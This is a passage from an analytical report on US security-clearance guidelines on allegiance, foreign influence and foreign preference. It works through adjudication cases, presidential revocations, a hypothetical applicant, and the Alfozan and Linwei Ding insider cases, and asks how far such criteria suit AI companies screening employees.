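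The planned evasion and the church attack were clearly conduct. But the membership also counted, even though it had not raised a concern about allegiance. Similarly, Oppenheimer's board found him loyal but held his associations and advice against him under other headings. Whether the system judges opinions therefore depends on how officials use the guideline on personal conduct as well as the one on allegiance.

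In the next case the judge did find a disqualifying condition, though the facts were much weaker. On 13 January 2021, a week after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, a service member at an American base abroad reported two stickers on a contractor's car. One was a symbol of the Three Percenters, a name that some armed militias use. The other was a symbol of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of child abusers. The contractor had bought both on eBay for a total of $30.

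Military criminal investigators decided within two days that he was not suspected of a crime or of being an insider threat. But his commander barred him from US bases in the country for ten years, for the stickers and for distributing extremist material. He lost his job and had to move back to the United States, which he estimated cost him about $100,000. The Pentagon later moved to deny him a clearance under the guidelines on allegiance, personal conduct and use of information technology.

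Loughran (2023), in *ISCR Case No. 22-00849*, treated the two stickers differently. He found that the Three Percenter sticker established nothing, because the FBI had warned that using the symbol was not independent evidence of belonging to a militia, and nothing on the man's computer showed an interest in one. The man had followed QAnon much more closely, reading its websites on a government computer and emailing its material to three colleagues.

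Loughran did not believe that the applicant had ever meant to support violence. But some QAnon followers had taken part in the attack on the Capitol, and the applicant's connections to QAnon "brought him into association" with them, which was enough to establish two disqualifying conditions. Loughran then found the concern mitigated because the applicant's interest was limited, he had thought of QAnon as a sort of online puzzle, and he had given it up. Colleagues, including retired officers, also testified or wrote that the attack had appalled him. The applicant got his clearance in October 2023, about two and a half years after the military suspended his access.

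In effect, the disqualifying conditions covered a man whose association consisted of reading, forwarding and displaying things, but the mitigating conditions also applied to him. The final result depended on what he had understood and intended. Someone who had read the same material and done nothing violent, but still believed it at the hearing, would have had a harder case.

Under an order that governs contractors' cases, an adverse decision "shall in no sense be a determination as to the loyalty of the applicant", as Loughran notes. This may reassure applicants, but a person refused under a guideline headed "Allegiance to the United States" will find it hard to explain to the next employer that the decision was not a judgment of their loyalty.

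### The FBI and the attack on the Capitol

The FBI decides on its own employees' clearances, and it used Guideline A in several cases connected with 6 January 2021. The facts are less certain than in cases where a judge published a decision, because the public knows about them mainly from letters and the two sides' accounts.

Brett Gloss, an agent, was at the Capitol that day. The FBI (2023) told Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, in a letter that it had suspended Gloss's clearance in March 2022 over allegiance, personal conduct and criminal conduct, and revoked it in May 2023. According to ABC7's *On eve of hearing, FBI says it revoked security clearances*, the letter stated that Gloss had knowingly entered a restricted zone, voiced support for the people who broke into the building, and given false or misleading information about it in an interview. If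 this is accurate, the FBI hardly needed Guideline A, because the trespass and the falsehoods would have been serious under other guidelines, and his expressions of support mattered because they concerned a crime he had seen at close range.

The case of Marcus Allen, another FBI employee, is much less clear. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the bureau revoked his Top Secret clearance on grounds of personal conduct and allegiance. The FBI claimed that he had failed to give an agent relevant information about people suspected of crimes at the Capitol. Allen's lawyers at Empower Oversight (2023) argued that the real cause was what he wrote to colleagues about the FBI's leadership in September 2021, and that the law protected this as a whistleblower's disclosure.

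The FBI restored Allen's clearance in 2024, more than two years after suspending it, according to *FBI agent regains security clearance wins back pay after retaliation* (2024), a repost of a New York Post report. He also received back pay, and his representatives withdrew their retaliation complaints. The settlement shows that the bureau was willing to trust him with its secrets a year after it had officially doubted his allegiance, but it does not establish who was right.

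The House Judiciary Committee's *Whistleblowers* (2022) describes a letter in which Jordan had accused the FBI of "purging" employees with conservative views. Jordan was a partisan critic, but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General later found faults in the process that made such complaints more plausible. The FBI's security investigators lacked training and guidance on inquiries that intrude into activities the Constitution might protect, especially in cases under the guidelines on allegiance and personal conduct. Supervisors did too little to check how investigators prepared for interviews, and investigators did not consult lawyers enough about what they could properly ask. The Inspector General made three recommendations to fix these faults.

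These are failures of investigation rather than adjudication. A careful adjudicator might have disregarded an employee's politics, but by then an investigator could have asked colleagues about them. Any employer that adopted a test including "sympathy" would have to decide what its staff may ask to find it.

### Clearances withdrawn by the president

The most prominent revocations of recent years did not involve the guideline. In March 2025 President Trump ordered every department and agency to revoke any active clearances held by people he named. According to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), they included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, the former Republican congresswoman Elizabeth Cheney, and Letitia James, the attorney general of New York. They also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, one of whom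 had complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine.

Other presidential orders that spring targeted law firms. Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* summarises the stated reasons. One firm had represented the former special counsel Jack Smith, another had rehired a lawyer who had worked on Robert Mueller's investigation, and a third, Perkins Coie, had worked for Clinton's 2016 campaign.

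Representing a client and hiring a colleague are lawful associations. Guideline A requires a link to force or other unlawful means, and the closest thing to such an allegation was the phrase "dishonest and dangerous activity" in the order against Perkins Coie. The president told the agencies what to decide, whereas an adjudicator applying the guideline would have needed evidence against particular people and had to consider mitigating factors.

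Zaid sued in May 2025. In December Judge Amir Ali barred the government from enforcing the memorandum against him and refused to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025) quotes Ali describing the case as "the government's retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers". PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025) reports that the memorandum also targeted 14 other people, whom the ruling did not help.

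The government told Ali in January 2026 that it would obey the order while it appealed. It left open whether intelligence agencies might revoke the clearance again for new reasons, as Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reports.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026), the government's appeal brief argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over access to secrets and that judges may not second-guess its decisions. This argument does not depend on Zaid being disloyal. It is a respectable argument, because the guidelines rest largely on presidential orders and bind agencies rather than the president, and ODNI states in the directive that they create no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Judges also know much less than intelligence agencies about what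 a given person might do with a given secret.

The argument is harder to accept once its full consequences are spelled out, as the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, did before the federal appeals court in Washington on 14 May 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. Kambli agreed that no court could review the revocations and said the only remedies were impeachment, elections and new laws. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government took the same position on revocations based on race or religion, or on someone's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

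Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, tried to win the case without asking the judges to assess a security risk. Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports his argument that Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal. In earlier cases an agency had begun the process and weighed the facts, but here the president made the decision first and told the agencies to carry it out. Judge Neomi Rao, whom Trump appointed, pressed Lowell on whether the courts could hear the case at all.

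Lowell's distinction seems sound but limited. Deference makes sense when an official has predicted how reliable someone will be, because a judge is poorly placed to make a better prediction. If nobody made such a prediction about Zaid, the court can ask why the government acted, and it doesn't need to judge the risk itself to do so. But a future administration could avoid this scrutiny by first having an agency compile a file with little in it. A ruling for Zaid might then protect people from open retaliation but do little to prevent disguised retaliation.

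The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. It heard the law firms' cases on the same day, and on 19 November 2026 their lawyer, Paul Clement, still spoke of its opinion as yet to come. *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that Clement could see the government going to the Supreme Court, particularly if the judges divide. Meanwhile, others may sue as Zaid did. In August, Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, announced that he would sue to get his clearance back, according to Newsday's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

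## Foreign influence: when family, money and contacts abroad count against a person

Guideline B, on foreign influence, can apply to someone simply because their parents still live abroad, whereas Guideline A applies to things people have done, said or believed.

ODNI treats divided allegiance and exposure to foreign pressure or inducement as separate concerns, and a person can raise either without the other. A scientist who invests in his native country's missile industry because he wants it to succeed has divided loyalties, even if nobody there pressures him. An engineer may be completely loyal to the United States but have a sister whom a foreign security service could arrest. She might hand over a secret to get her sister released, which would do the same damage as handing it over out of disloyalty.

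### What can count against someone

The guideline has nine disqualifying conditions:

- contact with a relative, friend, colleague or anyone else who is a citizen or resident of a foreign country, if it creates a heightened risk of exploitation, inducement, manipulation, pressure or coercion;
- connections abroad that create a potential conflict between the duty to protect information or technology and a desire to help a foreign person, group or country by providing it;
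- failure to report or fully disclose a foreign association when required;
- counterintelligence information indicating that the person's access may be an unacceptable risk;
- sharing a home with someone of any citizenship, if the relationship creates a heightened risk of foreign pressure or inducement;
- substantial business, financial or property interests in a foreign country or a foreign-owned business that could expose the person to a heightened risk of influence or a conflict of interest;
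- unauthorised association with a known or suspected agent, associate or employee of a foreign intelligence service;
- signs that foreign officials or nationals are trying to make the person more vulnerable;
- conduct, especially abroad, that may leave the person open to foreign pressure.

Only three of these necessarily describe something wrong or unwise that the applicant did: the undisclosed association, the unauthorised association and the compromising conduct. The rest can apply to someone who has done nothing wrong. For example, signs that foreigners are trying to influence a person are evidence of what the foreigners are doing, and the person may not have noticed.

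Opinions hardly matter under this guideline. The closest it comes to considering them is the "desire to help" in the second condition, which applies only if the person also has a connection abroad and a potential conflict over protected information. An applicant who admires Chinese industrial policy but knows nobody in China meets none of the nine conditions.

The nine general factors are mostly about conduct, so they fit Guideline B awkwardly, since much of it concerns circumstances. A person in debt can start repaying the bank, but someone with a brother in Moscow can't change that fact by behaving differently. Two of the factors, the potential for pressure and the chance that the situation will continue, are clearly relevant, but decisions depend mostly on the guideline's own mitigating conditions.

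### Heightened risk, the country, and ties to the United States

ODNI does not define "heightened risk". The sensible reading is a risk greater than the ordinary risk of having a relative in another country, since "heightened" would add nothing if any foreign relative were enough. On this reading, an adjudicator has to point to something more, such as the relative's job, how close the two people are, or who controls the relative's income.

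The country is often the most important of these. ODNI tells adjudicators to consider, among other things, whether the country is known to target US citizens to obtain classified or sensitive information, and whether it is associated with a risk of terrorism. The guideline neither names nor ranks countries. The country matters because the danger usually comes from its government rather than from the relative. For example, an official who can stop a retired schoolteacher's pension might use that power to put pressure on her relative in the US.

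The mitigating condition that matters most to immigrants concerns conflicts of interest. An applicant can satisfy it by showing that they feel only minimal obligation to the foreign person, group or country. Or they can show "deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties" in the United States, strong enough that the adjudicator can expect them to resolve any conflict in favour of the US interest. ODNI sets no minimum number of years for these ties. Marriage, children, a home, a career and long residence would all be evidence.

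This condition answers the concern about divided loyalty better than the concern about coercion. An applicant with a life in California could lose a great deal by betraying secrets, especially if they went to prison. But if someone threatens their parent, having that life does not reduce what they would lose by refusing to cooperate. An adjudicator who relies on deep ties is predicting that the applicant would refuse and let the parent suffer, and a mortgage or a marriage is not very good evidence of that.

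### An invented case: parents in Shenzhen

A hypothetical applicant, a software engineer, moved from Shenzhen to the United States ten years ago and has since become a citizen. She needs a clearance for a job with a defence contractor. She calls her parents in Shenzhen every week and visits them every other year. Her father has retired from a state-owned telecoms company. She owns a half share, worth $200,000, in a flat in Shenzhen. Her husband is American and has no foreign ties of his own. They live in California and have $500,000 of equity in their house and $300,000 in savings. She reported all of this on her questionnaire.

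Two disqualifying conditions fit her fairly clearly. She is in close, regular contact with her parents, and an adjudicator would almost certainly regard China as a country that targets Americans for information, so the risk is heightened. Her share of the flat is a substantial property interest that local officials could threaten.

It is arguable whether the condition on conflicts of interest applies. She presumably wants to help her parents, but nothing suggests that she wants to do so by giving anyone technology. A strict adjudicator could reply that the condition requires only a potential conflict, which would become real if an official asked her for technology in return for leaving her parents alone.

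The other six do not apply on the known facts. She disclosed her contacts, lives with someone who creates no foreign risk, and has no known association with an intelligence service. She has no reason to think anyone is trying to influence her, and she has done nothing on her visits home that she would want to hide. However, the government might hold counterintelligence information she doesn't know about. In contractors' cases, the order reproduced in the Department of Defense directive allows officials to rely on some classified evidence after giving the applicant only a summary of it.

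She then has six mitigating conditions to try:

- *She is unlikely to have to choose between a foreign interest and the American one.* Her father's retirement helps, because he no longer has an employer who could order him to ask her for things. But he may still depend on a state pension, and the country counts against her. This is weak.
- *She has no real conflict of interest.* She cannot claim that her sense of obligation to her parents is minimal, and it would be strange to trust her more if it were. She has to rely on her ties to the United States, which are good. Whether ten years is "longstanding" is a matter of opinion.
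- *The contact is casual and infrequent.* Weekly calls to one's parents are neither.
- *The contact is on US government business, or the agency has approved it.* It is a private family matter, and no agency has approved it.
- *She has promptly followed the agency's rules on reporting foreign contacts.* As a new applicant she has no such record yet, though her full answers on the questionnaire help her credibility.
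- *The foreign property is too small or too routine to be useful as leverage.* Her share of the flat is a fifth of the couple's wealth. Losing it would hurt but not ruin them, so she has a fair argument.

Her case therefore depends mostly on her life in California. The flat is a minor problem. The harder question for the adjudicator is what she would do if someone threatened her parents. Nothing in her file can settle that, and the doubt rule counts that uncertainty against her.

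She could still get a clearance, since some of the Top Secret approvals that GAO criticised in 2009 went to people whose files raised concerns about foreign influence. An adjudicator who thought the risk was manageable could also approve her with a condition, perhaps that she not work on Chinese telecoms networks.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose her parents had retired to Toronto, and the flat was there too. Her conduct, her character and her closeness to her parents would be the same, but her case would be easy, because Canada is much less likely to threaten an elderly couple to obtain American secrets.

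If the parents stayed in Shenzhen and she sold her half of the flat, she would remove one disqualifying condition and little of the risk. If her father still worked at the telecoms company as a senior manager, she would be worse off, because the state would have a hold over his job as well as his pension, and a manager might have colleagues who were interested in what his daughter does. If she had arrived three years ago and was single and renting, she would lose most of her evidence of deep ties. (She would probably not yet be a citizen either, which creates a separate problem.)

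A contact she failed to disclose would hurt her case more than any of these. Suppose she messages a former classmate every month, he now works for the Shenzhen city government, and she left him off the form. If she forgot him, the condition on failure to disclose could still apply, since its wording does not require intent. If she left him off deliberately, the guideline on personal conduct would apply as well. Her defence depends on an adjudicator believing her about her loyalties, and that would be harder after she had concealed the kind of tie the government most wanted to know about. She would probably be refused a clearance even if the classmate's job was routine.

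A request for information has a less obvious effect. Suppose she has held her clearance for a year when, at dinner in Shenzhen, a former colleague of her father's asks which customers her company works for. She changes the subject and reports the conversation the following week.

She did what a cleared person should do. Promptly following the reporting rules is a mitigating condition, and ODNI separately tells adjudicators to consider whether someone who already holds a clearance reported a problem voluntarily and answered questions truthfully. Her refusal to answer is also better evidence of loyalty than her house is. But the dinner may be a sign that someone is trying to exploit her, which is a disqualifying condition, and she can no longer argue that such an approach is unlikely. Her agency might decide that she has proved herself, or that the next request will come with a threat.

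If an agency revoked her clearance for this, its other employees would learn not to report such dinners. If she had not reported hers and the agency found out, she would almost certainly lose her clearance for hiding an approach from someone who might work for an intelligence service. If she had answered the question, the main concern would no longer be foreign influence.

### The engineer accused of bugging OpenAI

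The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). A grand jury indicted him on that charge on 27 October, according to 世界新聞網's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*, which cites the San Francisco Chronicle. The charge is narrower than much of the coverage suggests, since the offence does not require any connection to a foreign country. It carries up to five years in prison.

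Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September. They say its contents were encrypted and that he had no authority to attend the meetings there. In a 23 November filing, described in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), they said his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations, sorted by date and renamed by content. They also said his phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company.

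Most of the allegations about Saudi Arabia come from the bail dispute, in which prosecutors tried to show that he might flee. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported their claim that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages in 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join an AI initiative. He allegedly agreed, but not until his OpenAI stock had vested. The company had given him a $2.2 million equity grant and a $385,000 salary.

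Prosecutors also allege that he was in contact with Saudi communications ministry officials, including the minister, and searched OpenAI's internal systems for details of the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, the state-backed Saudi AI company. At least some of his Saudi contacts were hardly secret. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that the minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September.

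He had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby for 12 October. Prosecutors say that after his arrest a Saudi military official arranged for his wife and son to leave. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, the defence replied that the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. The same foreign tie can look like state support or a family connection, depending on who describes it.

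Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. His lawyers deny that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. OpenAI said it had no sign of improper access to its model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

The prosecutors have not been entirely consistent. In mid-November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on 24 November, one of them said investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements could be true, since an engineer's computer may hold secrets he did not steal, but neither is a spying charge.

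Judge Alex Tse said at that hearing that there was "no spy story" before him at present. He ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The next day, prosecutors asked for him to be returned to custody, and a judge was due to hear their motion on 3 December 2026, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The court had set his trial for 20 January, though the defence planned to seek a delay.

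If an adjudicator had applied Guideline B to him in early September without knowing about the recorder, the file would have contained only his life in the United States and the Saudi contacts that prosecutors describe. He had real ties to the United States. He had lived there for 15 years, held a green card since 2020 and applied for citizenship, and he had friends who would later guarantee half of his bond. But he was also in frequent contact with officials of a foreign government that was dealing with his employer, and had agreed to work on that country's AI programme once his shares vested.

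If that account is accurate, the adjudicator would probably have refused him a clearance. His contacts were neither casual nor rare, his job gave him access to information those officials might want, and his plan to leave made it hard to be confident that he would put American interests first. The royal's messages would also count as an inducement, even if they were an ordinary attempt to recruit a talented compatriot.

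The adjudicator would have reached the same result if Alfozan had never recorded anyone. Guideline B measures exposure, and an open, lawful conversation about a job in Riyadh creates the same exposure. So his arrest is poor evidence of whether the guideline works, as an acquittal would be. One case cannot settle whether people with foreign ties betray secrets more often than others.

The case is more informative about what a company could find out. The allegations about his private messages became public only after the FBI had arrested him. OpenAI might have noticed the round table with the minister, and perhaps the internal searches. But a routine check of the conference room uncovered the recorder, and would have done so no matter who had put it there. Hiding a recorder in an employer's conference room would also raise a concern about personal conduct even if the engineer had no foreign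 ties.

### Does the guideline penalise ancestry?

A test that counts foreign relatives against applicants will fall mainly on immigrants and their children, because they are most likely to have parents in Shenzhen or cousins in Riyadh. It will fall most heavily on those from countries that the United States distrusts. They did not choose their relatives and usually cannot cut ties with them without cruelty. On this view, ODNI treats some citizens as less trustworthy because of where their families come from, without saying so openly.

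ODNI's reply is partly in the guidelines themselves, which prohibit discrimination by national origin and require adjudicators to judge each case on its own merits. The conditions also concern contacts, property and relationships, not descent. A fourth-generation Chinese American from California who knows nobody in China meets none of them, while an Irish American who marries a woman from Shenzhen and calls her parents every week may meet the first.

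These examples show that ancestry and foreign influence are different, and an adjudicator who refused the Californian a clearance because of her surname would be breaking the rules. But the reply does not address the effect on the much larger number of people who have both foreign ancestry and close ties abroad. The engineer with parents in Shenzhen has to overcome a doubt that a colleague with parents in Cleveland never faces, although both may be equally loyal.

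ODNI would presumably say that this is unavoidable, because foreign governments choose whom to target and the guideline only follows them. That is a fair answer if the ties really do make betrayal more likely and adjudicators weigh them carefully. But adjudicators may not always do so, since the Swedish evaluators in Malmgren and Dahl's study did not all react the same way to the same country. Some of what looks like an individual assessment of a tie may be the evaluator's feeling about the country.

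The ban on discrimination also gives a refused applicant little protection, because the applicant cannot enforce the directive in court. A private employer would be in a different legal position and could not protect itself just by copying ODNI's sentence into its own policy. It would also have to apply the test to a workforce in which foreign parents, foreign property and weekly calls abroad are normal.

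## Foreign preference: acting for another country, and the problem of employees who are not citizens

Under Guideline C, on foreign preference, an adjudicator looks at what an applicant has already done and whether it shows a preference for another country over the United States. The engineer with parents in Shenzhen would raise no concern under this guideline, because she has done nothing on China's behalf. She raised one under Guideline B, on foreign influence, because of what Chinese officials might do to her family. Under that guideline, the adjudicator estimates what other people could get an applicant to do.

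Someone can also raise concerns about foreign preference without raising any about foreign influence. An American with no family or property abroad might take a job in a foreign defence ministry because he admires the country. Nobody has threatened or bribed him, though his salary would soon give the ministry some influence over him.

ODNI lists six disqualifying conditions:

- applying for or acquiring citizenship of another country;
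- failing to report a foreign passport or identity card to a security official when required;
- failing to use a US passport to enter or leave the United States;
- taking part in foreign activities, such as taking or seeking any job, position or political office in a foreign government or military, or otherwise serving a foreign interest in a way that conflicts with US national security interests;
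- using foreign citizenship to protect financial or business interests abroad in violation of US law;
- an act of expatriation, such as declaring an intention to renounce US citizenship.

All of these conditions are things a person does or fails to do. Nobody meets one just by having a sympathy or a relative, so Guideline C is closer to a pure test of conduct than the other two loyalty guidelines.

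### What changed in 2017

Guideline C used to be much stricter about dual citizens. ClearanceJobs called the revision of Guideline C the only major change in the 2017 guidelines. Under the 2005 wording, US citizens could be disqualified for using any right or meeting any obligation of citizenship in any other country, including travelling on a foreign passport. For example, a dual citizen of the United States and Canada who would not renounce Canadian citizenship and give up the passport had no mitigating condition to rely on.

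From 2008, the intelligence agencies' separate rules for access to compartmented intelligence were more relaxed, letting dual citizens exercise some rights of their foreign citizenship if the other country did not pose a heightened risk. In theory, an American with a British passport could qualify for some of the most restricted intelligence and still be ineligible for an ordinary clearance.

ODNI now says that dual citizenship is not disqualifying by itself, and neither is applying for foreign citizenship or using the rights that come with it. There must be an "objective showing" that the foreign involvement conflicts with US national interests, or that the person tried to conceal it. The list above still begins with applying for foreign citizenship, but this is consistent with ODNI's position if that condition only prompts the adjudicator to look for conflict or concealment.

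The old rule was harsh but easy to apply, and it treated every country alike. The new one requires adjudicators to decide which foreign citizenships conflict with American interests, so a dual citizen of Britain has probably gained far more from the change than a dual citizen of Iran.

### A passport and a job

A programmer from Cleveland, for example, might have an Irish passport and Irish citizenship through her Irish father. She uses the passport to get through Dublin airport faster and shows her US passport whenever she enters or leaves the United States. None of this conflicts with American interests, and she has concealed nothing, since she listed the Irish passport on her questionnaire. A mitigating condition also covers dual citizenship that comes solely from a parent or from birth abroad, if there is no evidence of foreign preference. Before 2017 she would have had to give up the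 passport to get a clearance.

Suppose she left the passport off the form because she thought it would look bad. Ireland is no more of a threat than before, but she has failed to report a foreign passport and tried to conceal it. Because she did this deliberately, the personal conduct guideline also applies. Her best hope is to correct the form before anyone confronts her, which is a mitigating condition under the personal conduct guideline but not under Guideline C.

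Finally, suppose she reported the passport, got her clearance, then took a paid part-time post advising Ireland's transport ministry and told her agency a month after starting. Telling the agency helps her credibility but does not remove the concern, because the guideline's wording covers any type of employment in a foreign government, even if the job itself does not conflict with US interests. She would have a good answer if US law authorised the work or the head of her agency had approved it beforehand.

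According to ClearanceJobs, the guideline accepts no other excuse for a post like this. The text seems slightly more lenient, because another mitigating condition covers a preference for a country that "poses a low national security risk". That should describe Ireland, but the condition would not help her if the ministry were Chinese.

ClearanceJobs finds that condition hard to believe. Taken literally, it would let someone who prefers a friendly country to the United States see American secrets. The article suggests that ODNI meant foreign "involvement" rather than preference, which seems right. Friendly governments want secrets too, and a person who put Ireland first would have a motive to supply them. Much of Guideline C deals with passports, permissions and paperwork, which are only weak evidence of which country someone would choose.

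### Employees with another country to prefer

Guideline C is written for US citizens, who have a duty to prefer the United States over other countries, but many people at AI companies are not US citizens. A French citizen who trains models in San Francisco on a work visa, for example, enters the country without a US passport because he cannot have one. He could offer to renounce his French citizenship, which ODNI treats as mitigating when a foreign citizenship conflicts with US interests, but renouncing it would leave him stateless.

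The results are absurd because ODNI wrote the guideline for people who could hold a clearance, which he could not. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states that non-citizens do not qualify. A green card would not help him, since the contractors' rules make only citizens eligible, as ClearanceJobs (2018) explained.

The government can give a non-citizen access to classified information through a Limited Access Authorization. The authorization covers one programme or project, goes no higher than Secret, and ends when the project does. DCSA treats any access beyond its scope as a compromise of classified information. The employer must first obtain either a written decision that the government may disclose the information to this person or an export licence. DCSA then requires the kind of investigation that it uses for Top Secret.

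These authorisations are meant to be rare. A Defense Department checklist, copied by ATO Pathways, allows them only when a specific defence project urgently needs a person's unusual skill and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is available. The person may not represent a foreign government. The December 2025 edition, STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2025), still refers to "rare circumstances".

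A person's usefulness normally plays no part in a clearance decision, but here it is the reason the government considers them at all. The government accepts that the person's allegiance may be to another country and limits what they can access. An AI company could restrict access by project in the same way, but it could hardly treat each foreign employee as a rare exception when it employs many of them.

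A French or Chinese citizen at such a company breaks no duty by preferring France or China. One could object that duty is irrelevant because the guideline is meant to predict risk. An engineer who would put China's interests ahead of his employer's might be more likely to hand over model weights, even if his preference is blameless.

That is true, but the acts listed in Guideline C would not help a company find him. Seeking a post in a foreign government is informative about an American citizen because few Americans do it. Nearly every Chinese citizen who travels abroad uses a Chinese passport, so using one does not distinguish a future thief from his colleagues. Conduct that is unusual among honest employees of any nationality, such as secretly working for somebody else, would be more informative.

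### Linwei Ding's other jobs

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He became a permanent resident in 2021, so for most purposes he was no longer a "foreign person" under US export rules. He worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, where the company trains its AI models.

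Like every Google employee, he had signed an agreement not to take other work that directly related to Google's business or conflicted with its interests, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). In May 2022 he began copying confidential material into the notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. By the following spring he had moved 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to government figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

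Meanwhile, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu formally offered him the job of chief technology officer in June 2022, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and he accepted, according to The Wire China, which followed the trial. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for large clusters of AI chips. That November he pitched it to investors in Beijing, promising in a slide to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. He was still employed by Google and had not told it about either company.

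A San Francisco jury convicted him on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarised evidence that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets and had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. In his application he said he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

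In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's economic espionage convictions for lack of evidence but upheld the seven for theft of trade secrets, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires an intention to benefit a foreign state, or knowledge that the theft will do so, while ordinary theft of trade secrets does not. At a hearing in June, Chhabria had explained that the evidence of Ding wanting to work with Chinese state bodies dated from the autumn of 2023, months after the thefts that prosecutors had put to the jury.

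On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding also received two years of supervised release and must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

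Ding's wish to help China was the weakest part of the case against him. The prosecutor told the jury that wanting China to succeed was not a crime. Google could show that Ding had broken his agreement without proving this wish, and he would have broken it just as clearly by secretly running Zhisuan from Toronto or Palo Alto.

Most of the government's criteria for this kind of behaviour are outside Guideline C. Under the personal conduct guideline, an adjudicator can consider whether someone broke a written commitment to an employer, deliberately gave an employer false information, released proprietary information or seriously misused an employer's time. None of these conditions depends on citizenship. Guideline C's concern with concealment carries over better than the rest of that guideline, because an employer can require everyone to declare outside work and can treat a French engineer who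 hides it the same as an American one.

Secret outside work is still an imperfect warning sign. Ding's lawyers argued that he was doing what many Silicon Valley founders do, planning a company while preparing to leave his job, and that being a bad employee is not a crime. A company can apply a lower standard than a criminal court when it decides who keeps a sensitive role. But if it treated every undeclared side project as a sign of theft, it would mostly flag people who only wanted to work for themselves.

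A company could also enforce a neutral rule unevenly, for example by questioning only its Chinese staff about their outside interests. Chhabria had a similar worry about the Ding prosecution, saying in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that the government would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

The rule also only helps if the company learns of the work. On 8 December 2023, after Google noticed a new batch of uploads, one of its investigators asked Ding on a video call whether he had another job. He said no. He was in China, and a colleague had been scanning his badge at the office in California to make it look as though he was there. The investigator had him sign a statement that he had deleted Google's files, and closed the case. Google learned about Zhisuan three weeks later from a tip.

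Ding uploaded his first 129 files on 21 May 2022, about three weeks before Rongshu formally offered him a job, so even an honest declaration of that outside job would have come after the uploads began.

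## Do the criteria pick out people who betray trust?

Linwei Ding had ties to China that an adjudicator would have noticed, but thousands of engineers who have never stolen anything have similar ties. A criterion has predictive validity if people who meet it are more likely to betray their employer than people who do not. Suppose one in 500 people with relatives abroad became spies, compared with one in 5,000 people without them. Having relatives abroad would then be a useful warning sign. If the rate were one in 1,000 in both groups, an employer would learn nothing about who was likely to spy by asking about relatives, even if many spies had relatives abroad.

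### The government's review of the evidence

The government had a consulting firm examine this question for its own guidelines. EASI Consult (2009) reviewed the social science behind the guidelines on allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. ODNI released the paper in 2016 under the Freedom of Information Act. The firm assessed the 2005 wording, and ODNI has since rewritten Guideline C (foreign preference), so the findings apply less well to that guideline than to those on allegiance and foreign influence.

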